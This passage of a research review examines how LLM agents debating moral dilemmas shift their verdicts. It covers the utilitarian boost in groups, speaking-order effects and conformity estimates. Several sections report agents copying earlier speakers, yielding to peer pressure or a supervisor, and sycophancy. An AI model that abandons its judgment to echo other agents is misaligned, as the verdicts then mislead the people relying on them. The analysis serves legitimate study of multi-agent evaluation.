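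One discussion illustrates how ratings can climb. An enemy doctor in wartime orders a parent to choose one of two children for fatal experiments, and will take both if the parent refuses. The first agent rated making the choice at 2 and the second at 3. Their next ratings were 4 and 5, both later reached 6, and one of them gave a 7 in private. The agents had raised most of the substantive points (coercion, guilt, the child who could be saved) within two messages. The second agent then suggested that choosing could be an act of "moral resilience", and after that the two mostly praised and restated each other's points while the ratings kept rising. At times they wrongly treated the complexity of the case as a reason for a higher score. This is a single transcript, and other discussions may have gone better.

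### What changes in a group's reasoning

In people, part of the explanation seems to be emotional. In Keshmirian's earlier experiments with human groups, published in 2022, anxiety was lower when the groups became more utilitarian. That fits the idea that sharing responsibility makes it easier to endorse harming someone. The models' language changed in a partly similar way. A program that labels emotions in text classified 39% of the arguments written alone as disgust and 37% as neutral. For arguments from groups, disgust fell to 19% and neutral rose to 51%, while fear rose slightly, from 20% to 24%. This doesn't show that the agents felt calmer, because an agent in a conversation also thanks its partner and summarises, which could make an argument read as more neutral even if its moral content stayed the same.

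Keshmirian and colleagues also used two psychological tools to find out which part of utilitarian thinking grows stronger in a group. One of them, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, is a set of statements that measure two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everybody's well-being, even when it requires personal sacrifice. Instrumental harm is willingness to hurt some people for the greater good. A person can hold one attitude without the other. For example, someone might give half their income to strangers abroad and still refuse to harm one person to save five.

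The other tool is the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. Ordinary trolley problems cannot separate these three influences, because the best outcome always requires the agent to act and to break a moral rule. The CNI model adds three kinds of dilemma. The table shows what an agent would do in each kind if it considered only consequences, considered only norms, or simply preferred to do nothing.

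| Kind of dilemma | Only consequences | Only norms | Prefers inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting helps most and respects the norm | Act | Act | Refrain |
| Acting helps most but breaks the norm | Act | Refrain | Refrain |
| Refraining helps most and respects the norm | Refrain | Refrain | Refrain |
| Refraining helps most but breaks the norm | Refrain | Act | Refrain |

The model's usual form turns this into probabilities. C is the chance that the agent decides by consequences. N is the chance that it follows the norm if consequences have not decided the matter, and I is the chance that it refrains if neither has. In a trolley-style dilemma, the second row of the table, the chance of acting is

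P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With C at 0.3 and both N and I at 0.5, an agent acts in the trolley problem 47.5% of the time. Suppose this rises to 55% after a discussion. C could have risen to 0.4, or either N or I could have fallen to about 0.29. Answers to the trolley problem alone don't show which of these happened, but answers to the other three kinds of dilemma do. A rise in C would make the agent less likely to act where refraining helps most, whereas a fall in I would make it more likely to act in all four kinds.

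In studies of human groups that used the CNI model, C rose while N and I stayed roughly the same, meaning that people in groups paid more attention to outcomes without becoming less sensitive to rules. The six language models changed in different ways. GPT-4.1 became more focused on outcomes and more impartial. Llama 3.3 favoured the greatest overall good even when this broke norms. Qwen3 and QwQ became more likely to endorse taking action when action brought the most benefit, and Qwen2.5 hardly changed outside the personal dilemmas.

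Keshmirian and colleagues describe Gemma 3 as utilitarian only when the action stays within moral norms, yet it had the largest boost on personal dilemmas, where the action means harming someone directly. Both findings could be true, since the tests used different stories, but then the CNI result does not explain Gemma 3's boost. The same doubt applies to the other models to some degree, because a change on one questionnaire is only indirect evidence about why ratings changed on another.

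There is better support for treating the ratings as a measure of utilitarian reasoning. Keshmirian's team had people read about 1% of the models' arguments and rate how utilitarian each one was, and these ratings correlated with the models' own scores at 0.58. The team calls this alignment with human moral intuitions, which goes too far because the participants judged how utilitarian the arguments were, not whether their conclusions were right.

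### Two deontologists, mixed models and a model on its own

The most useful results for debates between ethical frameworks come from follow-up tests in which Keshmirian and colleagues changed who was in the pair. In one test, they told agents to reason in a deontological, utilitarian or neutral way. When two deontological agents talked, their ratings became more utilitarian, rising by 0.377 between the first round and the joint judgment (p = 0.010). When a deontologist talked with a utilitarian, the ratings fell by 0.323 (p < 0.0001).

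The two deontologists moved towards utilitarian answers even though neither had instructions to defend utilitarianism. This rules out the explanation that groups shift because a utilitarian member persuades the others. It also means that a panel's persona files are a poor guide to the answers it will reach after discussion.

Both results may occur without any utilitarian boost, because personas may wear off during discussion. Suppose a model without a persona would rate an act at 3, a deontological persona starts it at 2, a utilitarian persona starts it at 6, and discussion moves each agent halfway back to 3. Two deontologists then move from 2 to 2.5, which looks like a utilitarian shift. In a mixed pair, the deontologist rises to 2.5 and the utilitarian drops to 4.5, so the pair's average falls from 4 to 3.5, which looks like a deontological shift. These numbers are invented, but the models'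 averages alone were on the low side of the scale, so a utilitarian persona had more room to move down than a deontological persona had to move up.

Testing a pair of utilitarian agents and a pair of neutral agents would help to separate the explanations. If personas wear off, the utilitarian pair's ratings should fall substantially and the neutral pair's should not change. If discussion itself makes answers more utilitarian, the neutral pair's ratings should rise. The main experiment was close to the neutral-pair test, because its agents had no assigned theory, and their ratings rose on personal dilemmas. Fading personas therefore cannot explain the original rise, though they may explain much of the change in the seeded pairs.

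Keshmirian and her co-authors suggest that mixing moral frameworks is a promising way to undo the boost. They may be right, but the fall of 0.323 is relative to the pair's own first round, so it doesn't show that the pair finished below a single model with no persona. In the invented example, the mixed pair drops by half a point and still ends up at 3.5, above the single model's rating of 3. A direct comparison with the single-model baseline would show whether mixing frameworks removes the boost.

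Pairs of copies of the same model gave ratings 0.29 more utilitarian than models judging alone, while pairs of different models gave ratings 0.30 less utilitarian. Discussion therefore does not always make models more utilitarian, and the increase seems to depend on discussion with a copy. One plausible reason is that a copy tends to produce arguments its partner already accepts, whereas a different model is more likely to dispute them.

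Some kinds of variety may not help. Pairs of models of different sizes produced an estimate of 1.40, far larger than the others. It has the same sign as the estimate for pairs of copies, which would suggest a strong utilitarian shift. But a summary of the study, Papernotes' *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, describes it as a shift towards deontology. Because the direction is unclear, designers should not count on a small model to restrain a large one.

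In the last of these tests, a single model repeatedly criticised and revised its own reasoning, to check whether longer reflection without a group is enough to make a model more utilitarian. The conference poster describes this test but doesn't give its result. Papernotes reports no significant boost, but that account is second-hand and needs confirming. If it is correct, extra reasoning time is probably not the cause, and a partner is needed. There could still be a small effect that the test didn't detect, particularly if it was smaller than the main one.

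None of these tests isolates the effect of the instructions. Only the group prompt included the goal of reaching a consensus, which the prompt for a model judging alone left out. An instruction to agree doesn't favour either direction, since two agents could as easily agree on 2 as on 6. But it could amplify any small existing tendency, because it gives each agent a reason to follow when its partner moves. Running the same groups without the word "consensus" would be an easy way to check this.

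### Groups of six, with and without a supervisor

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked whether models' individual answers to moral questions predict their answers as a group. They tested six models, most of them small: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3. The questions came from the Greatest Good Benchmark, which expands the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to 90. Models rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

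The agents worked in four arrangements:

- Six copies of one model held a round-robin debate.
- One agent from each of the six models held a round-robin debate.
- The six different models talked only to a supervisor, which summarised the others' answers and tried to bring everyone to a single answer.
- The supervisor also tried to talk the agents out of their first answers.

Each discussion lasted four rounds. In the round-robin debates, the group's answer was its average rating in the last round. The researchers formed 12 new groups for every question and shuffled the speaking order in each group, because order can affect a verdict.

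Their comparison has an advantage over the one in the study of utilitarian boosts because models that answered alone got the same prompt as models in groups, including the statement that they were part of a group. Any differences must therefore come from the discussion itself, not from being told about a group.

The group's answers differed from those of single models. For most models, statistical tests did not support using one model's answers to predict the group's. The average of the six models' separate answers also predicted the mixed group's answers poorly. Erisken and colleagues suggest amplification as one mechanism. The agents seemed to reinforce one another's views and take stronger stances, which moved ratings towards the ends of the scale.

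Amplification is different from a utilitarian boost, and on some questions the two would move ratings in opposite directions. Suppose discussion increases a group's distance from the midpoint of 4 by half. An average of 5 would rise to 5.5, but GPT-4.1's average of 2.66 on personal dilemmas would fall to about 2. Discussion in triads raised GPT-4.1's ratings instead, and discussion also raised the ratings of the other five models, although all of them started below the midpoint on average. Amplification therefore cannot explain the boost in general. In *MAEBE*, single models mostly gave low scores for instrumental harm and high scores for impartial beneficence. If groups had amplified both tendencies, they would have become more impartial but less willing to harm people for the greater good.

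The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since one asked about doctors and parents in vivid situations and the other about general statements. The agents in *MAEBE* also had only one sentence to give their reasons, which left little room for the gradual reinterpretation that took place in the wartime discussion. But the different results make it risky to assume that a debate on a new question will move towards utilitarian answers.

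The wording of the questions also affects the scores. Erisken and colleagues reversed every statement and the scale, so a consistent model should give the same number both times. One original statement holds that causing extreme pain to people in an experiment is morally correct if it guarantees a painkiller for millions. The reversed statement holds that letting the millions go on suffering is morally correct, rather than causing that pain. Most models' scores for instrumental harm changed a lot, and some crossed the midpoint. Llama's scores were stable on instrumental harm but changed on impartial beneficence. The wording affected groups about as much as it affected single models.

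The researchers suspect that safety training makes models react most to whichever harm comes first in the question. That is possible, but some of the inconsistency may come from the reversal itself. Another statement in the benchmark makes it a moral duty to share food equally with a stranger in a survival situation, and its reversal makes it a duty to put one's own supply first. Many sensible people would reject both because they think sharing is admirable but optional. Someone who answers "disagree" each time scores 2 on the original and 6 on the reversal, a four-point gap even though the answers are consistent. Readers would want to know how many of the 90 pairs have this problem before treating a group's score as a moral position.

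Erisken and colleagues also had another language model classify the reason that each agent gave for its answer. In groups of copies of a single model, the classifier attributed convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42.7% of those from Llama, but only 4.3% for DeepSeek and 0.2% for Gemini. In the mixed group, it did so in 30.7%. Agents with a supervisor did not settle on the kind of reasoning that the supervising model usually favoured. But when the supervisor tried to change their answers, the share attributed to peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%, while the classifier found flattery of the supervisor in only 0.3% of cases.

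These percentages are a rough guide to conformity at best, because they describe only what agents wrote. They miss any agent that follows the majority but gives an independent-sounding reason, and Gemini may just tend to mention the other agents less. Still, the figures make it plausible that replacing one member of a panel with a different model could change how quickly the panel agrees.

### Error, improvement or bias

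Whether the utilitarian boost is a change for the worse depends partly on which moral theory is correct. A utilitarian would welcome it because it moves answers towards utilitarianism, and also because it may make judgments more consistent. In the doctor's dilemma, the same patient dies for the same reason whether the doctor uses poison or the override. If a model judging alone is harsher about the poison, it is responding to how hands-on the killing is, which a utilitarian considers irrelevant. A discussion that raises ratings for personal harm and leaves those for impersonal harm unchanged would then bring the model's judgments of the two cases closer together.

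A deontologist could agree that the two acts are alike and conclude that both are forbidden. On that view, the group should have closed the gap by lowering its rating of the override, not raising it, because the doctor has a duty not to kill a patient and discussing the case with a colleague does not weaken that duty.

Utilitarians also have reason to worry about this shift. The dilemmas stipulate that the doctor knows what the patient will do and that killing is the only way to prevent it. In a real hospital, neither would be certain. If a doctor believes that a patient will cause five deaths, but such beliefs are right only 15% of the time, killing the patient saves 0.75 lives on average and ends one. Firm rules against killing protect people from overconfident calculations, so a group of medical assistants that has become less sensitive to those rules could produce worse outcomes by utilitarian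 standards. The risk depends on what caused the shift, because greater attention to consequences would include attention to the chance of being wrong, whereas a weaker response to norms or a preference for action would not.

One can also criticise the boost without deciding between the theories. Two copies of a model have the same training and have read the same dilemma, so neither has information the other lacks. If their verdict differs from that of one copy, then either the discussion brought up a good reason that the single copy had missed or the verdict depends on something irrelevant. The first can happen, and the case for debate rests entirely on it. But a good reason should still be good when a different model hears it. Keshmirian and colleagues found that pairs of copies and pairs of different models moved in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if discussion mainly uncovers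 reasons that any careful judge would accept.

On present evidence, "bias" seems the most accurate word for the shift in groups of copies, at least until somebody shows which arguments produce it. But the single model wasn't necessarily right. Its lower rating may reflect a trained reluctance to approve of harm, and a discussion might correct that reluctance for poor reasons.

The bias is a problem for anyone who uses debate to apply a chosen set of credences. Suppose a designer gives utilitarianism a quarter of the weight on a panel of four agents, all running on the same model. If discussion also makes the other three agents more tolerant of harming one person to help many, utilitarian considerations will influence the verdict more than the designer intended, and the weights won't show this. Recording each agent's verdict before the discussion would at least make the shift visible. Keshmirian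 and colleagues recommend building dissent into the group and using moral benchmarks that test models together as well as individually.

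## How speaking order shapes verdicts on everyday dilemmas

In round-robin debate, only the first speaker gives a verdict without hearing anyone else's. In a study released in October 2025 and last revised in 2026, Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured how much this matters by running the same models on the same dilemmas under both protocols.

The dilemmas came from 3,272 posts that appeared on the forum "Am I the Asshole" between January and March 2025, recent enough that the models had probably not seen them in training. Only the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most were kept. For each post, an agent chose a verdict and gave up to two paragraphs of reasons. The forum's five verdicts are that the narrator is at fault, that the other party is, that both are, that neither is, or that the post leaves out something essential.

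The three agents, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had no assigned ethical theories. The models stayed the same when the protocol changed, so a large difference between protocols must come from what each agent sees and when. Zargari Marandi (2026) points out in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* that studies of debate usually fix the protocol and vary the models instead, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

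Personas would have added a third influence, alongside the underlying model and the speaking order. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues gave their agents an age, gender, country, social class, ideology and personality, and found that these traits affected both the opening stances and the outcomes of debates on 131 relationship dilemmas. If an agent with a persona gives way, the reason could be any of the three. Leaving personas out removes that ambiguity, but then the study can't show whether a Kantian agent would hold out longer than a utilitarian one.

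### Pairs that answer in parallel

In synchronous debate, each pair of models usually agreed straight away. When they didn't, they had up to three more rounds.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
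| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The first three figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them is slightly wrong.)

The last column understates how readily Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts. It counts all 1,000 posts, but a debate ended as soon as the agents agreed, so on most posts they had no chance to change. Claude and GPT-4.1 initially disagreed on 339 posts. Claude changed its verdict on 282 of these (83%) and GPT-4.1 on 31 (9%). GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 posts, and Gemini changed its verdict 412 times and GPT-4.1 six times.

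As a result, the final verdicts in GPT-4.1's debates were much like its first verdicts, which mostly cleared the narrator. Gemini's most common change when debating GPT-4.1 was from blaming the narrator to blaming the other party. Claude's was smaller, from blaming both to blaming only the other party.

These figures don't show whether GPT-4.1 had the better arguments, because a model that simply repeats itself will also win most debates against models that change their answers more readily. If that happened, the consensus after four rounds reflects the leanings of the model least likely to change its answer, and is no better than that model's opening answer.

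A model can also change its verdict without adopting the other model's. Only 290 of the debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini ended in a later agreement, so Gemini must have changed its verdict in more than 120 debates that still ended in deadlock. For example, it could have moved from "the narrator is at fault" to "both are" while GPT-4.1's verdict remained that the other party was at fault.

Some of the apparent effect of debate appeared before the models had discussed anything. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also had each model judge every post alone, three times. When judging alone, Gemini cleared the narrator in 26% to 27% of posts and blamed both sides in 24% to 25%. In the first round of synchronous debate, it cleared the narrator in 51% to 52% and blamed both sides in 6% to 7%. Its first-round verdict matched its solo verdict on just over half of the posts, compared with 71% to 78% for Claude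 and 85% to 87% for GPT-4.1.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that Gemini is more sensitive to being told it is in a debate. That may be right, but the solo prompt also asked for a different output format and a shorter explanation, and either could have affected its verdicts. Either way, anyone comparing Gemini's solo verdicts with the final verdicts of a debate would mistake a shift caused by the prompt for an effect of discussion.

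### Pairs and trios that answer in turn

Round-robin debate turned GPT-4.1 from the least flexible model into one of the most compliant. When Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of posts, up from 66% when they judged independently. GPT-4.1 thus seems to have given a different verdict on roughly a quarter of the posts because it had read Claude's. Gemini similarly agreed with whichever model spoke first about 90% of the time, up from 53% or 54%.

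Claude behaved quite differently. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude second, they agreed in the first round on only 40% of posts, compared with 66% when they answered independently. If Claude had ignored GPT-4.1's answer, the rate would have stayed near 66%, so reading that answer seems to have pushed Claude away from it. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1 mostly blamed the other party, and Claude, after reading that case, looked for what the narrator had done wrong, but the published figures don't provide a test of this.

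If the agents in a round-robin debate agree in the first round, the debate ends before anyone has raised an objection. The second speaker has read only the first speaker's side and endorsed it. Synchronous debates can also end in the first round, but their agents have at least reached the same verdict separately, while the second speaker in a round-robin debate may just be repeating the first speaker's judgment.

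When all three models debated, they nearly always reached consensus. If Claude spoke first, the debate ended in the first round almost 90% of the time, whichever model came next. Speaking order also affected the verdict. When GPT-4.1 opened and Claude spoke last, the models cleared the narrator in over 70% of debates. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second, probably because Gemini then answered after a dissenting view.

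One published three-way debate is about a man who would rather put his savings towards moving house than take his girlfriend to Disneyland, although she calls the trip a dealbreaker. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude said that neither was at fault, and GPT-4.1, speaking third, began by agreeing with Claude. Gemini defended its verdict in the second round, but in the third it decided that both were to blame because the man had not looked for a compromise. Claude replied that some differences over money and personal comfort can't sensibly be settled by compromise. Gemini agreed with the other two in the fourth round.

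Gemini may have changed its position because of Claude's reply or because it was outnumbered two to one. Its last message mostly repeats Claude's first-round point that the couple are incompatible. GPT-4.1 spoke after Claude, so their agreement isn't evidence that they reached the same view independently. If GPT-4.1 had spoken before Claude, Gemini might have faced a different majority, or none.

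The safest design is to collect the agents' first verdicts in parallel and only then let them speak in turn. If the agents must speak in turn from the start, designers can run each case in several orders. They should not report a verdict as the panel's considered view if it depends on who spoke first.

### A model of inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all these debates to separate two tendencies. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to choose verdicts that others have already given. Each possible verdict v gets a score:

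score(v) = θ + φ + α × same + γ_prev × n_prev + γ_within × n_within

The terms are as follows:

- θ is how much this language model favours verdict v in general. GPT-4.1, for example, has a high θ for clearing the narrator.
- φ is how much this particular post favours verdict v, whichever model is judging.
- α is inertia. "Same" is 1 if the model chose v in the round before and 0 otherwise.
- γ_prev is conformity to earlier rounds, and n_prev counts how often v came up in them.
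- γ_within is conformity within a round, and n_within counts the earlier speakers in the current round who chose v. In synchronous debate this count is always zero.

The scores become probabilities through the usual formula for choices among several options:

P(v) = exp(score(v)) / Σ exp(score(u))

where the sum runs over all five verdicts u. Adding some amount x to a verdict's score therefore multiplies its odds against any other verdict by e^x. These are the estimates, with that multiplier in brackets:

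| | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia (α) | 2.11 (8.27) | 1.50 (4.49) | 1.04 (2.83) |
| Conformity to earlier rounds (γ_prev) | 0.26 (1.29) | 0.38 (1.47) | 0.01 (1.01) |
| Conformity within a round (γ_within) | 2.16 (8.68) | 0.05 (1.05) | 1.65 (5.21) |

Suppose a model in its first round is equally likely to choose either of two verdicts and has no chance of choosing the other three. If one earlier speaker has chosen the first verdict, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it rise from 1 to 8.68, a probability of about 90%. The probability is 84% for Gemini and 51% for Claude. If two earlier speakers have chosen it, GPT-4.1's odds are multiplied by 8.68 twice, and the probability rises to almost 99%.

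In the second round, inertia and conformity can pull in opposite directions. Suppose again that only two verdicts are in play and are otherwise equally attractive, and that the model chose one in the first round while its partner chose the other. In synchronous debate, the model has only its partner's first-round verdict to consider. In round-robin debate, a model that speaks second has also just heard the partner repeat it. Counting only the partner's verdicts in n_prev, the estimates give these chances that the model keeps its own:

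| Model | Synchronous | Round-robin, speaking second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 42% |
| Claude | 75% | 74% |
| Gemini | 74% | 35% |

GPT-4.1 was the most stubborn of the three models in the synchronous protocol, but more likely than not to give way in the other. In the actual synchronous debates, it held out even more often than 86% of the time, because it usually started from a verdict it strongly favoured. Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that inertia and sycophancy, the habit of telling others what they want to hear, depend on the interaction and are not fixed traits of a model.

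A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 may be easy to sway before it has given a verdict and hard to sway afterwards, whatever the protocol. Most round-robin debates in which it spoke after Claude ended in the first round, when it had no earlier verdict, so first rounds probably account for much of its conformity estimate. The 42% in the table would then be too low. However, GPT-4.1 also revised its verdicts more often in round-robin debate, especially when it spoke right after Claude, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Estimating within-round conformity separately for first and later rounds would settle the question.

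Claude's conformity estimate of 0.05 implies that it should agree with an earlier speaker about as often as it would independently, yet its agreement with GPT-4.1 dropped from 66% to 40%. The odds of agreement fell to about a third of their original value, so an estimate from the first rounds alone would be close to −1. The fitted estimate averages over later rounds and over debates with Gemini, where Claude may have reacted differently. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried two more elaborate versions of the model, Claude's estimate fell to −0.20 in both, still far from enough to explain the drop in agreement.

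The ranking of the three models stayed the same in those checks. One version of the analysis allowed inertia and conformity to interact, and it fitted the data better than the main analysis. It showed that a model is especially likely to repeat a verdict that an earlier speaker has just endorsed. The other version accounted for the dependence between verdicts within a debate, which lowered most estimates somewhat but did not change the contrast between GPT-4.1 and Claude.

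An earlier speaker gives a verdict and two paragraphs of argument, but the formula counts only the verdict. An agent that followed good reasons and one that followed the crowd would both get a high γ, so calling γ "conformity" overstates what it measures. Distinguishing these agents requires experiments that vary the reasons independently of the verdicts, as some later studies do.

### Shared values without persuasion

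Sachdeva and van Nuenen looked for signs of persuasion in the explanations. They started from *Values in the Wild*, a catalogue of more than 3,000 values that Anthropic researchers found in Claude's conversations with users, and narrowed it to 48 that matter in everyday disputes, such as personal autonomy, honest communication and child welfare. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each explanation with up to five of these values.

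GPT-4.1's explanations appealed more to consent, personal boundaries and autonomy, whereas Claude's and Gemini's appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared pairs of explanations using the Jaccard index, which is the number of values that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in either. If two explanations have five values each and share three, the index is 3/7, or about 0.43.

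The index rose during debates that ended in consensus and hardly moved in those that didn't:

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later: first round | Agreed later: last round | Never agreed: first round | Never agreed: last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | about 0.50 | 0.345 | 0.453 | 0.286 | 0.304 |
| Claude and Gemini | about 0.45 | 0.268 | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.305 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | about 0.42 | 0.274 | 0.418 | 0.229 | 0.270 |

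The first column gives reason to doubt that this pattern comes from agents persuading each other. Agents that agreed immediately, before exchanging a word, shared at least as many values as agents that reached consensus through debate. The figure for immediate agreement is an estimate, because the study reports a single average for all rounds in which two agents agreed. Subtracting the debates that took longer gives the estimate.

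One of the published examples shows why. A 17-year-old resents the adult half-sister and small niece his father has recently discovered, refuses to join in when they visit, and suggests that the half-sister is after money. Claude and GPT-4.1 answered in parallel, so neither had persuaded the other, yet both blamed him and mentioned his lack of empathy and the hurtful remark about money. The post contains a limited number of reasons for blaming him, and any model that blames him will use them.

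A change of verdict, whatever its cause, can therefore bring a change of values. The prompt asked the agents to state the verdict before the explanation. An agent that switched only because its partner kept its own verdict would still have to justify the new one, and would probably give the standard justification.

The same difficulty affects what Sachdeva and van Nuenen call inherited values, which an agent cites after changing its verdict and which its opponent, but not the agent itself, cited in the first round. They treat these as a proxy for the most convincing values in a debate. Claude and Gemini often inherited GPT-4.1's values of personal liberty, while GPT-4.1, in the few cases where it changed its verdict against Claude, most often inherited empathy. But clearing a narrator usually involves saying that they were entitled to set a boundary, so an agent that switches to that verdict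 may cite personal liberty whatever caused the switch. A better test would compare Claude's explanations after it switches to clearing the narrator with those it writes when it reaches that verdict on its own. Only values that are more common after a switch would suggest that the opponent's argument had an effect.

The labels are also fairly noisy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same explanations twice, the two sets of labels had an index of only 0.64. One of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand, and the match with Gemini's labels was 0.53, about the same as for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. Two different explanations that agree on the verdict score between 0.42 and 0.48, almost as high as one explanation labelled by two judges. The general pattern seems reliable, since relabelling everything with GPT-5 reproduced it, but small differences between individual values probably mean little.

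### What changed instructions can do

The original prompt made the correct verdict the agents' "number one priority" and told them not to switch to a wrong one for the sake of consensus. Removing this passage from the synchronous prompt hardly changed how often they revised their verdicts. Sachdeva and van Nuenen then tried two replacements. A "balanced" version made consensus and correctness equally important, and an "adversarial" version told each agent to win its opponent over. These are the shares of debates that ended in deadlock:

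| Pair | Original | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

The balanced prompt raised the share of posts on which GPT-4.1 changed its verdict from 3.1% to about 15% against Claude, and from 0.6% to about 11% against Gemini. GPT-4.1 still changed its verdict less often than either partner. Under the adversarial prompt, it never changed its verdict.

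Sachdeva and van Nuenen say that the balanced prompt did not substantially raise consensus. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, reports that changed prompts often increased disagreement between the models. The deadlock figures don't support either description very well. Deadlocks fell by a third between Claude and GPT-4.1 and by more than half between GPT-4.1 and Gemini. They rose only between Claude and Gemini, by 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

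That pair probably gained nothing because two flexible agents can swap positions in synchronous debate. If Claude blames the narrator and Gemini blames both sides, each may adopt the other's verdict in the next round, and they will still disagree. This doesn't happen when one agent keeps its verdict, so making every agent more flexible can help less than making only one more flexible. A round-robin second round would also prevent swaps, but it would introduce order effects.

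In another test, the agents were prompted to emphasise empathy and understanding. The share of GPT-4.1's messages citing this value rose from 26% to 49% in debates with Claude, and from 24% to 48% in debates with Gemini. For Claude and Gemini, the share rose from around 30% to about 40%. The number of rounds and the rate of changed verdicts stayed much the same.

One line of instructions could nearly double how often GPT-4.1 talked about empathy without noticeably affecting how readily it changed its verdicts. This fits the suspicion that personas influence an agent's stated reasons more reliably than its verdicts. It isn't a strong test, though, because an agent told to emphasise empathy can mention the word in passing, and a classifier may count that. A stronger test would check whether these agents blamed different people than agents without the instruction did.

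### Open models, and the limits of a single run

Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the pairwise debates with three open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 cleared the narrator in 91% of posts, even more often than GPT-4.1, and rarely changed its verdict. Its inertia was 2.29, the highest in the study. Its response to other speakers is less clear. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe it as lacking conformity, but the two values they give, 0.881 for earlier rounds and 0.497 within a round, would indicate moderate conformity on the scale used for the other models. The description would make sense if these were odds multipliers, since a multiplier below 1 makes a verdict less likely after someone else has chosen it.

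The two Llama models took part only in synchronous debates. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of debates, more than any other model, but 28% to 31% of its debates ended in deadlock, compared with 8% to 15% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The 8B model changed its verdict without reaching agreement with its partner in 21% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the other models. A high rate of changed verdicts can therefore reflect instability as well as open-mindedness, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen suggest that limited ability may stop a small model from debating consistently.

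The study ran each experiment once to save money. With 1,000 posts, the large effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but the outcome for any single post might change in a second run. In the published first-round figures, GPT-4.1 cleared the narrator about six percentage points more often against Gemini than against Claude, although it couldn't yet see what either had written. Its three solo runs differed by less than two percentage points. Perhaps being called Agent 1 or Agent 2 in the prompt affected its verdicts. The shift from 66% to nearly 90% agreement is too large for such an effect to explain, but differences of a few points between conditions deserve some caution.

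The value analysis used a list of values drawn from conversations in which people asked Claude for help. The list may miss considerations that rarely come up in those conversations, or describe GPT-4.1's and Gemini's reasoning in terms that suit Claude better. The prompt also cast the models as debaters in an evaluation. Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite evidence that models take firmer stances when given such a role, so they might behave differently in an ordinary conversation about someone's family.

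The biggest uncertainty is whether newer models behave the same way. Unlike current reasoning models, the three main models in the study answer without first working through a problem at length. A model that reasons first might form its own view of a post before weighing an earlier speaker's verdict, which would weaken the order effects, or it might use the extra reasoning to justify agreeing. GPT-4.1 and Claude, both released in early 2025, reacted in opposite ways to speaking second, so a designer can't assume that a new model will resemble either. The designer can easily repeat the test by having the new model judge a few hundred posts in parallel with a partner and then again after reading the partner's answers.

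## Persuasion and conformity among moral debaters

An agent may change its verdict because another agent gave it a better argument, because the others outnumber it, or because it would have answered differently the second time anyway. The conformity estimates from Reddit dilemmas do not separate these causes. Three experiments from 2026 varied the causes one at a time, but only one used moral questions.

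### Distance, ownership and allies

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas. The models range from GPT-4o and the small Qwen-2.5 7B to GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.7-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one dilemma, a scarce hospital bed can go to either a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. The model answers with a digit from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent). Wang and Koch recorded the probability the model gave to each digit, which shows uncertainty that the chosen digit alone would not.

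The first of their three studies tested how a model's response to an argument depends on how far the argued position is from the model's earlier answer. Each model saw a reminder of that answer and a short argument for a position one to six steps away. When the argument favoured a position two steps away, the probability Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that position rose by 39 percentage points, and the probability it gave its original answer fell by 54. At four steps, the probability of the new position barely rose, but that of the original answer still fell by about 35 points, so the argument made Claude less sure of its answer without persuading it to adopt the new one. Most of the other models behaved similarly, although DeepSeek-V3.2 responded more to distant positions than to near ones.

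Wang and Koch also report that newer models consider a wider range of positions before they start to resist. The evidence for this is thin because they could identify the point where resistance begins for only five of the eight models, and the margins of error for those five overlap.

If the distance effect holds on a panel, it favours compromise positions. A care ethicist who wants to give Jo's husband a week to confess is closer to both "tell her" and "keep quiet" than those verdicts are to each other, and so would have a better chance of persuading either side, whatever the merits of the argument.

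The second study kept the position the same but varied who it was attributed to. The prompt presented a particular digit as the model's own previous answer, the user's, or another AI assistant's. In a related test, the prompt attributed the digit to no one and just told the model to consider it carefully. The table shows how often the planted digit became more probable than the model's real answer.

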